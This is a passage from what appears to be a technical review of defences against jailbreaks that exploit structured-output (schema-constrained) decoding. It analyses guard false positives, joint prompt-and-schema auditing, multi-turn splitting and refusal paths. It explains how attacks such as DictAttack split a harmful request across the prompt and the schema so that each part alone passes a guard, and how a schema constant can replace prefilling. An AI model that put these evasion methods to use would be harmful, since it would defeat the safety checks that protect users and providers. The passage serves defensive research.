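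A screener could skip the extraction and send the whole schema to the guard. Zhang and colleagues don't say which they did. Several other studies suggest the choice matters, because guards can judge the same content differently when its format changes.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas provide the most direct evidence. To test whether the schema in their jailbreak made harmful text harder to recognise, they asked three small models to judge the complete jailbreak prompts. In the main condition, a model first copied out all the readable text, including every string inside the code. It then judged each piece separately and called the whole prompt harmful if any piece was. In another condition, the model reasoned in steps without copying out the text.

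| Model acting as guard | Simple safety question | Steps without copying | Steps with copying | False positives on borderline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B | 70% | 77% | 100% | 12% |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 61% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 64% | 87% | 3% |

The first three columns of figures are detection rates. Step-by-step reasoning added only 2 to 11 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the copying. The models could evidently recognise the harmful text, but often missed it when it was embedded in code. Llama Guard 4, a newer and larger model than the one in the EnumAttack test, caught 63% of the same prompts.

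The false positives come from 122 tasks that touch on sensitive subjects without being harmful, such as designing an access control system for a government building. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of these. The three models flagged at most 1% of plainly harmless tasks. It isn't clear how far these results apply to harmless schemas. The researchers report in an appendix that they inserted the tasks into their ten jailbreak templates, which contain schemas, but they write in the limitations section that they did not test harmless prompts with large schemas.

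Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas call their procedure a probe, not a defence. They designed it to explain the jailbreak and did not test it against attackers who know about it. Their schemas were Python code inside a prompt, not JSON schemas that control a mask. Extraction should be easier for JSON, though, because an ordinary parser can list every string in a schema, whereas a language model might skip one. The parser also uses far less compute.

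A change of format can also cause false alarms. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote AI agents' actions from JSON tool calls into shell commands with exactly the same effect. On one benchmark, this raised the share of harmless actions that four of five specialised guards wrongly blocked by 21 to 47 percentage points. The rate for one of them, TS-Guard, rose from 7.8% to 29%. A short parser that turned the commands back into JSON removed the problem. Large general-purpose models were much less affected, and none of the error rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 changed by more than 3.4 points.

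A smaller test in *Parallax* (2026) provides similar evidence. At its strictest setting, a security system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate agent actions, and a text classifier caused 14 of those errors. The classifier had been trained on examples of malicious prompts, with no structured data like the actions it was classifying. Llama Guard was built for conversations, so a plain sentence from a schema is closer to its intended input than the raw schema, with its brackets and keywords.

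Separating the strings also helps because harmless text around a request can change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to requests and found that guards' verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed in 24% of cases, while Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the Llama Guard family. A long schema could similarly change a guard's verdict on a harmful sentence inside it.

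But blocking a schema when any one string is flagged makes false positives add up. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless string with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks a harmless schema with *n* strings is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

The restaurant's longer schema has eight strings (four field names, three options and a description). With *f* at 1%, the guard would block this schema 7.7% of the time and a form listing 200 cities 87% of the time. To keep the rate for the city form down to 1%, *f* would have to be about 0.005%. Real guards should do better, because city names are unlikely to trigger them and their errors are not independent. Still, a threshold chosen for single messages may be much too strict for whole schemas. One compromise is to screen a list of short options as a single text and only the longer strings separately. With any arrangement,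 the developer has to measure false positives per schema, not per string.

### How many alarms would be genuine

Attacks are presumably rare compared with ordinary use, and this has a large effect on what an alarm means. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate on whole requests, and *π* for the share of requests that are hostile. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)}.$$

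Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are attacks and that a guard wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it detects 97.7% of the attacks, as Llama Guard 3 did on AdvBench, only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. A perfect detection rate would add just two more attacks. The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests flagged | Attacks flagged | Correct flags |
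|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 39,996 | 98 | About 1 in 410 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 98 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 98 | About 1 in 2 |

Measurements on real traffic show the same effect. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, cites an earlier comparison of three guards on real users' messages, a few percent of which were harmful. Of the messages each guard flagged, 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% were actually harmful. These shares would presumably have been far lower if only one request in 10,000 had been hostile, as in this example.

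Recent figures suggest that a 1% false-positive rate may be optimistic for chat messages. Versions of a guard called *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic. It is even harder to keep false positives low while detecting close to 98% of harmful requests. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared several new guards after setting each to flag at most 5% of safe items. The best caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best 66.1%. Schemas could be easier to screen than chat, since most consist of ordinary strings like "party_size", but that is a guess.

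False alarms are also easier to review for schemas than for chat messages, because an application sends the same schema again and again. Each false alarm therefore affects a whole application rather than scattered requests. Suppose the million requests use 10,000 different schemas. At a false-positive rate of 1% per schema, the guard wrongly blocks 100 of them. Each affected developer loses the feature completely, which is worse than losing one request in a hundred, but will probably notice while testing and can ask for a review. One person could reasonably check 100 schemas, whereas checking 10,000 requests would take a team. A slower, more accurate model could also recheck flagged schemas before the guard blocks them.

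### Schemas that have to mention harm

Some legitimate schemas contain the words a guard is trained to detect. A moderation service may ask a model to label messages as "harassment", "violent threat" or "none". A hospital form may list "overdose" among the reasons for a visit. Safety researchers' schemas are the hardest to screen, because a schema for auditing harmful answers can look just like an attack.

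Nobody seems to have measured false positives on any of these, or on ordinary production schemas. Zhang and colleagues report only how many attacks their schema guard caught, with no figure for the legitimate schemas it would have blocked. The nearest evidence comes from tests on ordinary text:

- **Harmless uses of alarming words.** *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested a guard on prompts such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of them.
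- **Medical questions.** Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four guard models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions. The guards prevented some harmful answers, but the researchers describe their blocking as brittle and say that a generic refusal isn't enough where a person needs safe medical advice.
- **Mentions of harmful acts.** In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), one rule told models to block text only if it gave usable instructions for a harmful procedure. Some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned one.

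These errors could also affect moderation and medical services, whose schemas name harmful things without asking for them. A guard may be less likely to flag a single word like "overdose" than a full question about one, so the error rates for schemas could be lower. They could also be higher, because a list of ten harmful categories gives the guard ten chances to flag it.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) ran security scanners on real Model Context Protocol servers with no known flaws. One scanner raised false alarms because it often treated ordinary abilities, such as file access, as evidence that a server had been compromised. The study looked for software vulnerabilities, not harmful requests, but it shows that a model reading tool descriptions can mistake normal functions for threats.

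It would be useful, and fairly easy, to run Llama Guard over the 9,558 public schemas that Geng and colleagues collected. Zhang and colleagues used 200 of these schemas to check that a method of safety training left ordinary structured output intact, but did not report running their schema guard on them. According to *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026), the collection draws on GitHub, a public schema library, Kubernetes (software for managing servers), an analytics company and the *Washington Post*. It probably contains few schemas from hospitals or moderation services, so a researcher would have to collect those separately.

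A hosting company could get a better answer by running the guard on its own traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything, then having people review a sample of what it flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, recommends using a service's own harmless traffic for such estimates and calculating what share of alarms would be correct at several possible attack rates. That would suit schema screening well, since there is no public figure for how often constrained-decoding attacks occur.

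## Checking the prompt and the schema together

DictAttack splits a harmful request between the prompt and the schema, so a guard that reads only one of them finds little harmful content. In the one published test, checking both together caught at most 28.6% of DictAttack requests, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that this kind of auditing is impractical. Some of their own results suggest otherwise. GPT-4o flagged only a quarter of these requests as an auditor, but it understood nearly all of them when it had to answer them.

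### Why two separate checks can both pass

Suppose Maria's friends have booked a surprise party, and the restaurant wants to block any message that would give it away. A request arrives with the prompt "Tell Maria what is happening on Friday" and a schema whose "event" field allows only the value "surprise party". The prompt is harmless on its own, since Maria might have an ordinary booking. The restaurant uses the same schema for messages to the kitchen, so that is harmless on its own too, but together they reveal the party to Maria.

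Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this formally for requests that a user splits over several messages. For a harmful goal *h*, a prompt *p* and a schema *s*, their definition becomes

$$p \nvDash h, \qquad s \nvDash h, \qquad p \cup s \vDash h,$$

where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve".

Making the separate guards stricter doesn't solve the problem. A guard that checks only the schema gives the same result whoever the message is for, so to protect the surprise it would also have to block messages to the kitchen.

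DictAttack works on the same principle, and a guard on the schema barely affects it. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) over the five public test sets. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested.

| Model | No guard | Llama Guard 3 reads the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.4% | 93.8% |
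| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4o-mini resists DictAttack best because it sometimes fails to put the request together, not because it refuses. Attacks like this need a model capable enough to assemble the request. In a separate test on 50 AdvBench items, Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, gave harmful answers to only 24% of DictAttack requests, while EnumAttack succeeded 84% of the time on the same model.

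Capable target models also give more useful answers. Zhang and colleagues scored answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro by multiplying the attack's success rate by the average of two ratings, for how convincing and how specific the answers were. DictAttack scored 0.98 out of 1, while AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of three prompt-only attacks, scored 0.87.

### How SelfDefend works

For their joint check, Zhang and colleagues adapted a defence that reads only prompts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SelfDefend*, run a second model alongside the one that answers:

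1. The server sends the request to both models at once.
2. The target model starts answering, but the server holds the answer back.
3. The second model, the auditor, looks for harm in the request instead of answering it.
4. If the auditor replies "No", meaning no problem, the server releases the answer. Otherwise it sends a refusal that names the offending part.

The auditor gets one of two instructions. In the direct version, it must quote any part of the request that breaks the rules. In the intent version, it must sum up the request's real aim in one sentence and then judge that sentence.

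The auditor gives most legitimate requests a very short verdict, so it usually finishes before the target does. In three of the four set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried, over 95% of normal prompts had no added delay. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent instruction, about 80% had none. A delay should matter even less with structured output, because a program usually has to wait for the complete JSON anyway.

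SelfDefend did well against some split requests. Wang and colleagues tested it on DrAttack, a jailbreak that splits a harmful request into pieces within a single prompt, and had each model check the requests sent to it.

| Model | ASR without SelfDefend | Direct instruction | Intent instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 78% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 4% | 13% |

The stronger auditor made a large difference, though these tests probably overstate all the figures because they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. A small auditor could also do well with the right training. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's answers to about 31,000 prompts. On the DrAttack prompts aimed at GPT-4, the copy that learned to quote offending parts missed 71%, while the copy that learned to state the intent first missed 18%. Llama Guard 3, which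 has a newer base model, missed 59%.

SelfDefend also rejected some legitimate requests. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of 805 ordinary instructions without it, 94.6% with the direct version and 97.0% with the intent version.

### What the joint check caught

Zhang and colleagues rewrote SelfDefend's instruction so that the auditor receives the prompt and the schema together. They used GPT-4o as the main auditor and tried Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the share of DictAttack requests on AdvBench that each flagged. Padding here means harmless extra wording in the schema.

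| What the guard reads | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only, no padding | 6.5% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Schema only, some padding (the main setting) | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Schema only, ten times the padding | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Prompt and schema together | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Prompt and schema in different turns | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The same three guards caught at least 90% of EnumAttack schemas.

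Llama Guard and GPT-4o clearly did better when they checked the prompt and the schema together, but it's hard to tell how much better because the paper doesn't give the amount of padding in the joint test. If there was none, adding the prompt to the schema improved GPT-4o's result by only 6.5 percentage points.

The paper also doesn't report the joint check's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it would block, and this is a bigger gap. A guard that flagged 28.6% of all requests at random would match Llama Guard's result. The server also can't reuse verdicts, as it can with schema screening, because the prompt changes from one request to the next. The guard has to run every time, and its false alarms will block individual requests that no developer sees while testing. If a joint check blocked 2.7% of legitimate requests, the share GPT-4 lost with the direct version of SelfDefend,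 a service with a million legitimate requests a day would block about 27,000 of them.

### The 75.8% figure

The paper's abstract reports that DictAttack keeps an ASR of 75.8% against the best guards. This is the share of requests that GPT-4o missed as a joint auditor, having flagged 24.2%. Without a guard, DictAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on 99.8% of AdvBench requests, or all but one of the 520, so Zhang and colleagues' formula for guarded ASR gives 75.6%. The formula assumes that detection is independent of success, but this makes little difference when nearly every attack works. The true figure is 75.8% if the auditor flagged the one failed attack and 75.6% if it didn't.

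That result isn't for the best guard, Llama Guard, whose 28.6% detection rate implies an attack success rate of about 71%. The paper's text gives a detection rate of only 18.5% for SelfDefend's best strategy, which would imply a success rate of about 81%, but its table gives 24.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Together, these figures suggest that between 71% and 81% of attacks would get through.

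Running both guards and blocking whatever either one flags would catch between 28.6% and 52.8% of attacks, depending on how much their detections overlap. Nobody tried this. Even in the best case, nearly half the attacks would succeed, and the combined system would raise the false alarms of both guards.

Zhang and colleagues compare DictAttack with three prompt-only attacks on GPT-4o. In PAIR and TAP, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a collection of successful strategies.

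| Attack | ASR without a guard | ASR with a guard |
|---|---|---|
| DictAttack | 99.8% | 75.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 96.0% | 26.0% |
| TAP | 24.4% | 0.4% |
| PAIR | 11.5% | 1.6% |

AutoDAN-Turbo is the most useful comparison, since it started out nearly as successful as DictAttack and lost 70 points. But the prompt-only attacks faced the best available prompt guard, while DictAttack faced the joint check with GPT-4o. The table therefore shows that current guards handle DictAttack much worse, but not how much of the difference comes from splitting the request.

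### What a better joint check would need

Zhang and colleagues blame the low detection rates on the schemas, which they consider too complex for language models to audit reliably. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o's results. As the target, GPT-4o pieced together and answered 519 of the 520 requests, so it could evidently understand the prompts and schemas. As the auditor, it received the same prompts and schemas and flagged 126.

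More likely, the auditor didn't assemble the request before judging it. A target has to assemble the request to answer it, but an auditor can reply "No" after judging two harmless-looking parts separately. The paper doesn't specify whether the joint check used SelfDefend's direct instruction or its intent instruction. Other experiments suggest that the choice of instruction could matter a great deal. The small models that Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested caught much more when they had to copy out the hidden text before judging it, and stating the intent first made the small SelfDefend model effective against DrAttack.

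A better joint check could therefore have the auditor write one plain sentence saying what the prompt and schema ask for together, such as "Tell Maria that there is a surprise party on Friday". A guard would then judge that sentence alone.

The auditor has to be about as capable as the target, or it will fail to piece together requests that the target can. Llama-3-8B's 24% suggests that a model of that size often can't do this. Llama Guard 3, which is no larger, may have reached 28.6% by reacting to particular words. All three auditors tested date from 2024 or earlier, while the targets in the wider study included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody seems to have published a joint-check result with a newer auditor. A hosting company could use the target model itself as the auditor. The model would read everything twice but write little the second time, so the cost should at most double.

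*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect a hidden request without fully understanding it. A model converts the prompt into a structured outline. A second step rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third checks whether anything important is missing from the rebuilt version. If a harmful request is disguised and scattered through the prompt, the outline tends to omit part of it, and the rebuilt version is vaguer than the original. A separate auditor reads the original prompt, and the system blocks the request if either route finds a problem.

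DoubtProbe did very well against the test attacks most similar to DictAttack. These attacks hide harmful requests in the structure of short Python programs, and with no defence they succeeded 96.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B. SelfDefend's intent version lowered that to 59.8% and DoubtProbe to 0.2%. On the full collection of 2,600 prompts, which includes these attacks, the direct auditor alone left an ASR of 8.7%, the outline route alone 0.4% and the two together 0.1%. DoubtProbe wrongly refused about 2% of harmless requests and added 5% to response times, though the timing test used only five prompts of each kind.

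There are several reasons for caution:

- **Other attacks.** Role-play jailbreaks, which don't break up the request, still succeeded 24.9% of the time. When attackers could keep adjusting their prompts against DoubtProbe, three automated methods succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time.
- **Choice of model.** With Llama-3.1-70B as the auditor, DoubtProbe wrongly refused 6.8% of ordinary instructions, up from 2.2%.
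- **Comparisons with other guards.** Yin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 83.4% of 805 ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues measured 1.4% on a set of the same name and size. The two teams must have set it up very differently.

Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe only on single text prompts, not on schemas, where it could raise false alarms or miss attacks. If an outline of a form with 200 cities shortened the list, the comparison would raise a false alarm. If an outline of a DictAttack request reproduced the prompt and the schema faithfully but never joined them, the rebuilt version would match the original and the request would pass. The two-step check avoids the second problem because it requires the combined meaning to be stated, but it hasn't been tested on schemas either.

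### When the parts arrive in different turns

An attacker can also send the two parts of a DictAttack request in separate turns of a conversation. A joint check that reads only the current request then checks the schema without the part of the prompt that gives it meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that detection fell to 5.3% for GPT-4o, 1.5% for Llama Guard and 0% for OpenAI's moderation service. All three figures match the schema-only results with the most padding, so the researchers may have reused those results, reasoning that the guard receives the same input in both cases. They give no success rate for this version of the attack, so it isn't clear how often a model combines parts that are far apart.

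The remedy is for the guard to read the earlier turns too, but Zhang and colleagues call this impractical. The guard would have to reread long histories at every turn, have as much context and reasoning ability as the target, and find a hidden request in a large amount of text.

The cost of rereading depends on how the server does it. If each of *T* turns adds *n* tokens, a guard that starts from the beginning every time reads

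$$n + 2n + \dots + Tn = \frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For 50 turns of 1,000 tokens, that is 1.275 million tokens for a conversation of 50,000. But the target has to take account of the same history at every turn, and servers avoid most of the repeated work by storing the model's intermediate results. A guard can do that too, and would then process each token about once. It also needs to run only on requests that come with a schema, although in some applications that is all of them.

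A hosting company should have access to the conversation history and a long enough context window to check it. The attack works only if the earlier turn is still in the target's context, so the server must have the text. If the company uses the target model as the auditor, the auditor has the same context length and ability as the target. Zhang and colleagues' objection is much stronger for small guard models, which most services would prefer to pay for.

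It is less certain whether a guard would find the request, and newer studies of ordinary conversations disagree. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which attackers spread a harmful request over the turns. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations where the attack succeeded, and in 15.1% of those where it failed. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own test set.

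The way this monitor combined evidence may explain much of the failure. Pratap and colleagues gave each turn a score ℓ, positive if the turn looked more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation and negative otherwise, and kept a running total:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when *G* passes a threshold. If every turn looks harmless, the scores are negative and the total stays at zero however long the attack goes on. Adding up scores for separate turns has the same weakness as checking the prompt and the schema separately. Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves because the original work didn't specify one, and they scored half the conversations by keyword search. Their result is good evidence against adding up scores, but little evidence of how a capable model would do if it read the whole conversation and stated what the conversation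 asks for.

Pramod and colleagues had better results on a test they built from 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests to an AI agent, and 583 harmless ones. Their proposed monitors, which assess the agent's actions, reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a monitor rated a randomly chosen harmful conversation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. These monitors use the agent's replies as well as the requests, so they are partly output checks. Pramod and colleagues also allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a large service could accept.

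All 17 monitor set-ups they tested were poor at flagging the split requests between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Timing should be less of a problem for a joint check on schemas, because the server can run it once per request, after the schema arrives and before it releases any of the answer. But neither Pramod and colleagues nor Pratap and colleagues included schemas in their tests, so the detection rate for a joint check that reads the whole conversation is still unknown.

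## Keeping a refusal available during decoding

Even when a harmful request passes every check on the prompt and schema, the model may still give a refusal a high probability. It can refuse only if the decoding mask allows it, so the decoding software can make an exception that always permits a refusal, regardless of the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both document such an exception, but neither explains how it works, and nobody seems to have measured attack success rates with and without it. EnumAttack and DictAttack each succeeded about 99% of the time on GPT-4o, whose interface already had the exception.

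### Adding refusals to the allowed outputs

Let *L(s)* be the set of outputs that a schema *s* accepts, and *R* a set of refusals. The server then allows the union of the two:

$$L'(s) = L(s) \cup R.$$

The server adds *R* after compiling the schema, so nothing in the schema can remove it. Zhang, Lu and Li showed that a refusal becomes impossible when the allowed outputs include no refusals. The union always includes all of *R*, so that condition never holds.

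The program that receives the output must be able to tell a refusal from data. This is easy with the restaurant's schema, because every valid booking starts with a brace and "I can't help with that" does not. But if the grammar accepts any text, that sentence could also be valid data. Starting every refusal with a reserved token that never occurs in ordinary text removes the ambiguity.

In their CCS paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest either never masking refusal words such as "sorry" or training the model to emit a reserved token when its output is becoming harmful. They tested neither. The reserved token looks like the better choice, because "sorry" can also be part of a guest's message, and a mask that always allowed it would let it appear in the middle of a phone number.

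If the mask allows a refusal, masking makes that refusal more likely, even when the request is harmless. In the earlier toy example, the model gave 0.90 to a refusal, 0.04 to an opening brace and 0.06 to everything else. If the mask allows only the refusal and the brace, the refusal's probability becomes 0.90 / 0.94, or about 96%. Suppose instead that a customer asks for a table, and the model gives 0.95 to a friendly opening such as "Sure", 0.04 to the brace and 0.01 to a refusal. The mask excludes "Sure", so the refusal's probability rises from 1% to 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, and the restaurant would lose a fifth of such bookings. Models trained on schemas should give the brace a much higher probability, but the risk remains wherever the allowed options have a small total probability before masking.

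The server can avoid the problem by deciding whether to refuse before it applies the mask. Two existing methods do something similar, though for other purposes:

- **A threshold.** *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to open each reply with a reserved token, either for refusing or for answering. The server refuses if the refusal token's probability is above a threshold that the operator chooses. The method can also use a separate token for each of five reasons for refusing.
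- **A short trial.** *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) protects refusals when a server makes a model's word choices more random. The server first takes the most likely token at each step and compares the result with a list of known refusal openings. It switches to random choices only if the model isn't refusing. An opening like "I" could go either way, so the trial continues until the answer is clear.

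A server could run the same trial without a mask, then start constrained decoding. For most requests, this would add only a few tokens.

### At the first token or throughout

If the model can refuse only at the first token, it loses the chance as soon as it writes the opening brace. To keep the chance open, the server has to accept any unfinished valid output followed by a refusal. Write Pre(*L(s)*) for the set of all beginnings of valid outputs, including the empty one, *r* for the reserved token and *T* for the texts that may follow it. The allowed outputs are then

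$$L''(s) = L(s) \cup \{\, x\,r\,t \;:\; x \in \mathrm{Pre}(L(s)),\; t \in T \,\}.$$

In practice, every token mask includes *r*. This could matter for DictAttack, where the model may put the harmful request together only after it has written part of the output.

Giving the model longer to refuse also produces more mistaken refusals, which add up over the tokens of a reply just as false positives add up over the strings of a schema. If the model emits *r* with a probability of 0.1% at each token, it has a 39% chance of refusing somewhere in 500 tokens. On harmless requests, even a probability of 0.001% per token would cause a mistaken refusal in 1 in 200 replies of that length. A threshold would help here too, because the server could ignore such low probabilities.

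Researchers have already trained models to emit reserved tokens in the middle of a reply. The model in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) can emit a reset token after writing something unsafe, then write a new reply. The server deletes everything before the reset. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, use smaller corrections. Their model emits one token for the type of harm and a second for the number of tokens to delete, then continues from there.

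Sel and colleagues tested this defence against an attack that inserts harmful text into the middle of an answer, much as a schema can. The attack success rate fell from 81% to 3% on Llama 3 8B and from 75% to 3% on Gemma 2 9B. Reinforcement learning without the special tokens reduced it only to 61% and 72%, respectively.

The attack inserted its text directly, not through a schema. Under constrained decoding, the mask would block the special tokens unless the software exempted them. Deleting text would also not help against a constant, because the software would return to a point where the schema allows only that constant and would write it again. Under a schema, a token that signals harm should therefore end the reply rather than trigger a repair.

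The server also needs a rule for what may follow the signal. If the model can write freely there, an attacker might get a harmful answer in the space meant for a refusal. A fixed message, or no text at all, would be safer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic document

OpenAI puts refusals in a separate part of its response. In its 2024 launch example, a field named "refusal" contains "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and the usual content is missing. OpenAI's current guide describes the same field for one of its interfaces and a separate type of content item for the other. If the response is streamed, the refusal is streamed too, under its own label.

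Anthropic signals a refusal through the stop reason, a short code for why a reply ended. According to Anthropic's guide, a refused request has the stop reason "refusal", its output may not match the schema, and the customer pays for the tokens generated. The mask doesn't apply to the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before its reply, so the model can consider a request before the schema constrains its output. Anthropic also adds a description of the expected format to the model's instructions, which might let the model notice harmful fixed text in advance. It is unknown how much either feature helps.

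Developers can't combine Anthropic's JSON outputs with prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. This blocks a well-known jailbreak method, but an attacker can get much the same effect by putting a constant in the schema's first field.

Neither company says whether a model can refuse after the first token, whether the model uses a reserved token to refuse, or whether a separate classifier makes the decision. Tests by outside researchers suggest that refusals can come from more than one source. When Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the 520 AdvBench requests as plain prompts, they received 489 short, nearly identical refusals, 25 longer ones and 6 harmful answers. They attribute the short refusals to an external guard that replaces the model's reply, and the longer ones to the model's training. The wording is weak evidence for this distinction, since safety training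 also produces stock phrases.

The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 41% of items, from Claude Opus 5 on 64% and from Claude Fable 5 on 80%. All the refusals had the stop reason "refusal", and some came from classifiers that look for cyberattacks. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that refused requests to Claude Fable 5.1 returned empty text. One set of prompts was never refused when its forty digits were written without spaces, but was refused 44% of the time when they were written with spaces, although the answers were the same. This suggests that the decision to refuse depended on the prompt, not the output.

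The mask doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the request, so the classifier could refuse under any schema. To catch EnumAttack, it would need to read the schema as well as the prompt. However, neither study was about schemas, and the refusals in them may not show how Anthropic's structured interface behaves.

In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the refusal value stays empty even when the model apologises and declines. Another participant tried several schemas. With a text field, the model wrote its apology in that field and left the refusal value empty. With only a whole-number field, one request returned a word count of 0 and again no refusal value. A later test with a number field, on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, did return a proper refusal.

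These are a few anecdotes about old models, but they fit the way masks work. A text field already lets the model write a refusal, so it may never use the separate refusal path. A program that checks only the refusal value would then store the written refusal as data.

The CCS paper left out Anthropic's interface, and nobody seems to have published a constrained-decoding attack on it. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the interface alongside OpenAI's and Google's, but only for accuracy in extracting data from documents.

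### A refusal option written into the schema

Developers don't have to rely on the provider. They can write a refusal into the schema themselves, as in this version of the restaurant's form:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reply": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "seating": { "type": "string", "enum": ["indoor", "terrace", "bar"] }
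          },
          "required": ["seating"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "cannot_book": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["cannot_book"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["reply"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model either chooses a table or explains why it can't. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the example wraps it in "reply". The output is valid JSON either way, so the restaurant's program won't crash.

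The multiple-choice study by Chen and colleagues offers the best evidence that an option like this can work. Its questions each had four harmful options and were spread evenly over five categories: public order, deception, violence, fraud and privacy. The study used seven versions of the prompt, ranging from an open question to one that also asked for a procedure and a better method. Harmful answers generally peaked at the fifth version, which asked for a choice and an explanation. Averaged over all models, the share of English replies with concrete harmful detail rose from 5.0% for the open question to 51.7% for the fifth version.

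The options seem to cause much of the rise. For GPT-4o, removing them cut the attack success rate from 31.0% to 8.7%, while dropping the request for an explanation barely changed it. In a separate test on four models, keeping the harmful questions but replacing the options with harmless ones reduced detailed harmful replies to 2% or less.

They then added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", to the English questions. The table shows the ASR before and after.

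| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

Five of the six models improved greatly. Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words 33.3% of the time. A token mask would have forced it to pick one of the five options instead of using its own words. If it had always picked a harmful one in those cases, its ASR would have risen to 98%.

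There are other reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to attacks. The study used no mask, and all six models it tested are now out of date. A safety instruction lowered GPT-4o's ASR to the same 1.3% without adding an option, so the option may work partly as a reminder. The researchers didn't test the option on the questions written by other models, which were much more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4's ASR reached 99.7% on questions written by GPT-5.

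A refusal option in the schema protects an honest developer's application from harmful prompts, or a form whose users fill in only some of the options. Attackers who write their own schemas will leave it out, so the server has to add the option itself.

### When the model doesn't use the exit

A refusal path has no effect if the model gives refusal a negligible probability. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The paper compares 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they often refused in open-ended form.

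The researchers estimated which token each model favoured at successive layers. With open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, and the models settled on a letter within a few layers (15 to 18 in Llama, 22 to 25 in Qwen). For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, its internal state was about a third as similar to the pattern associated with refusal in the multiple-choice version as in the open one.

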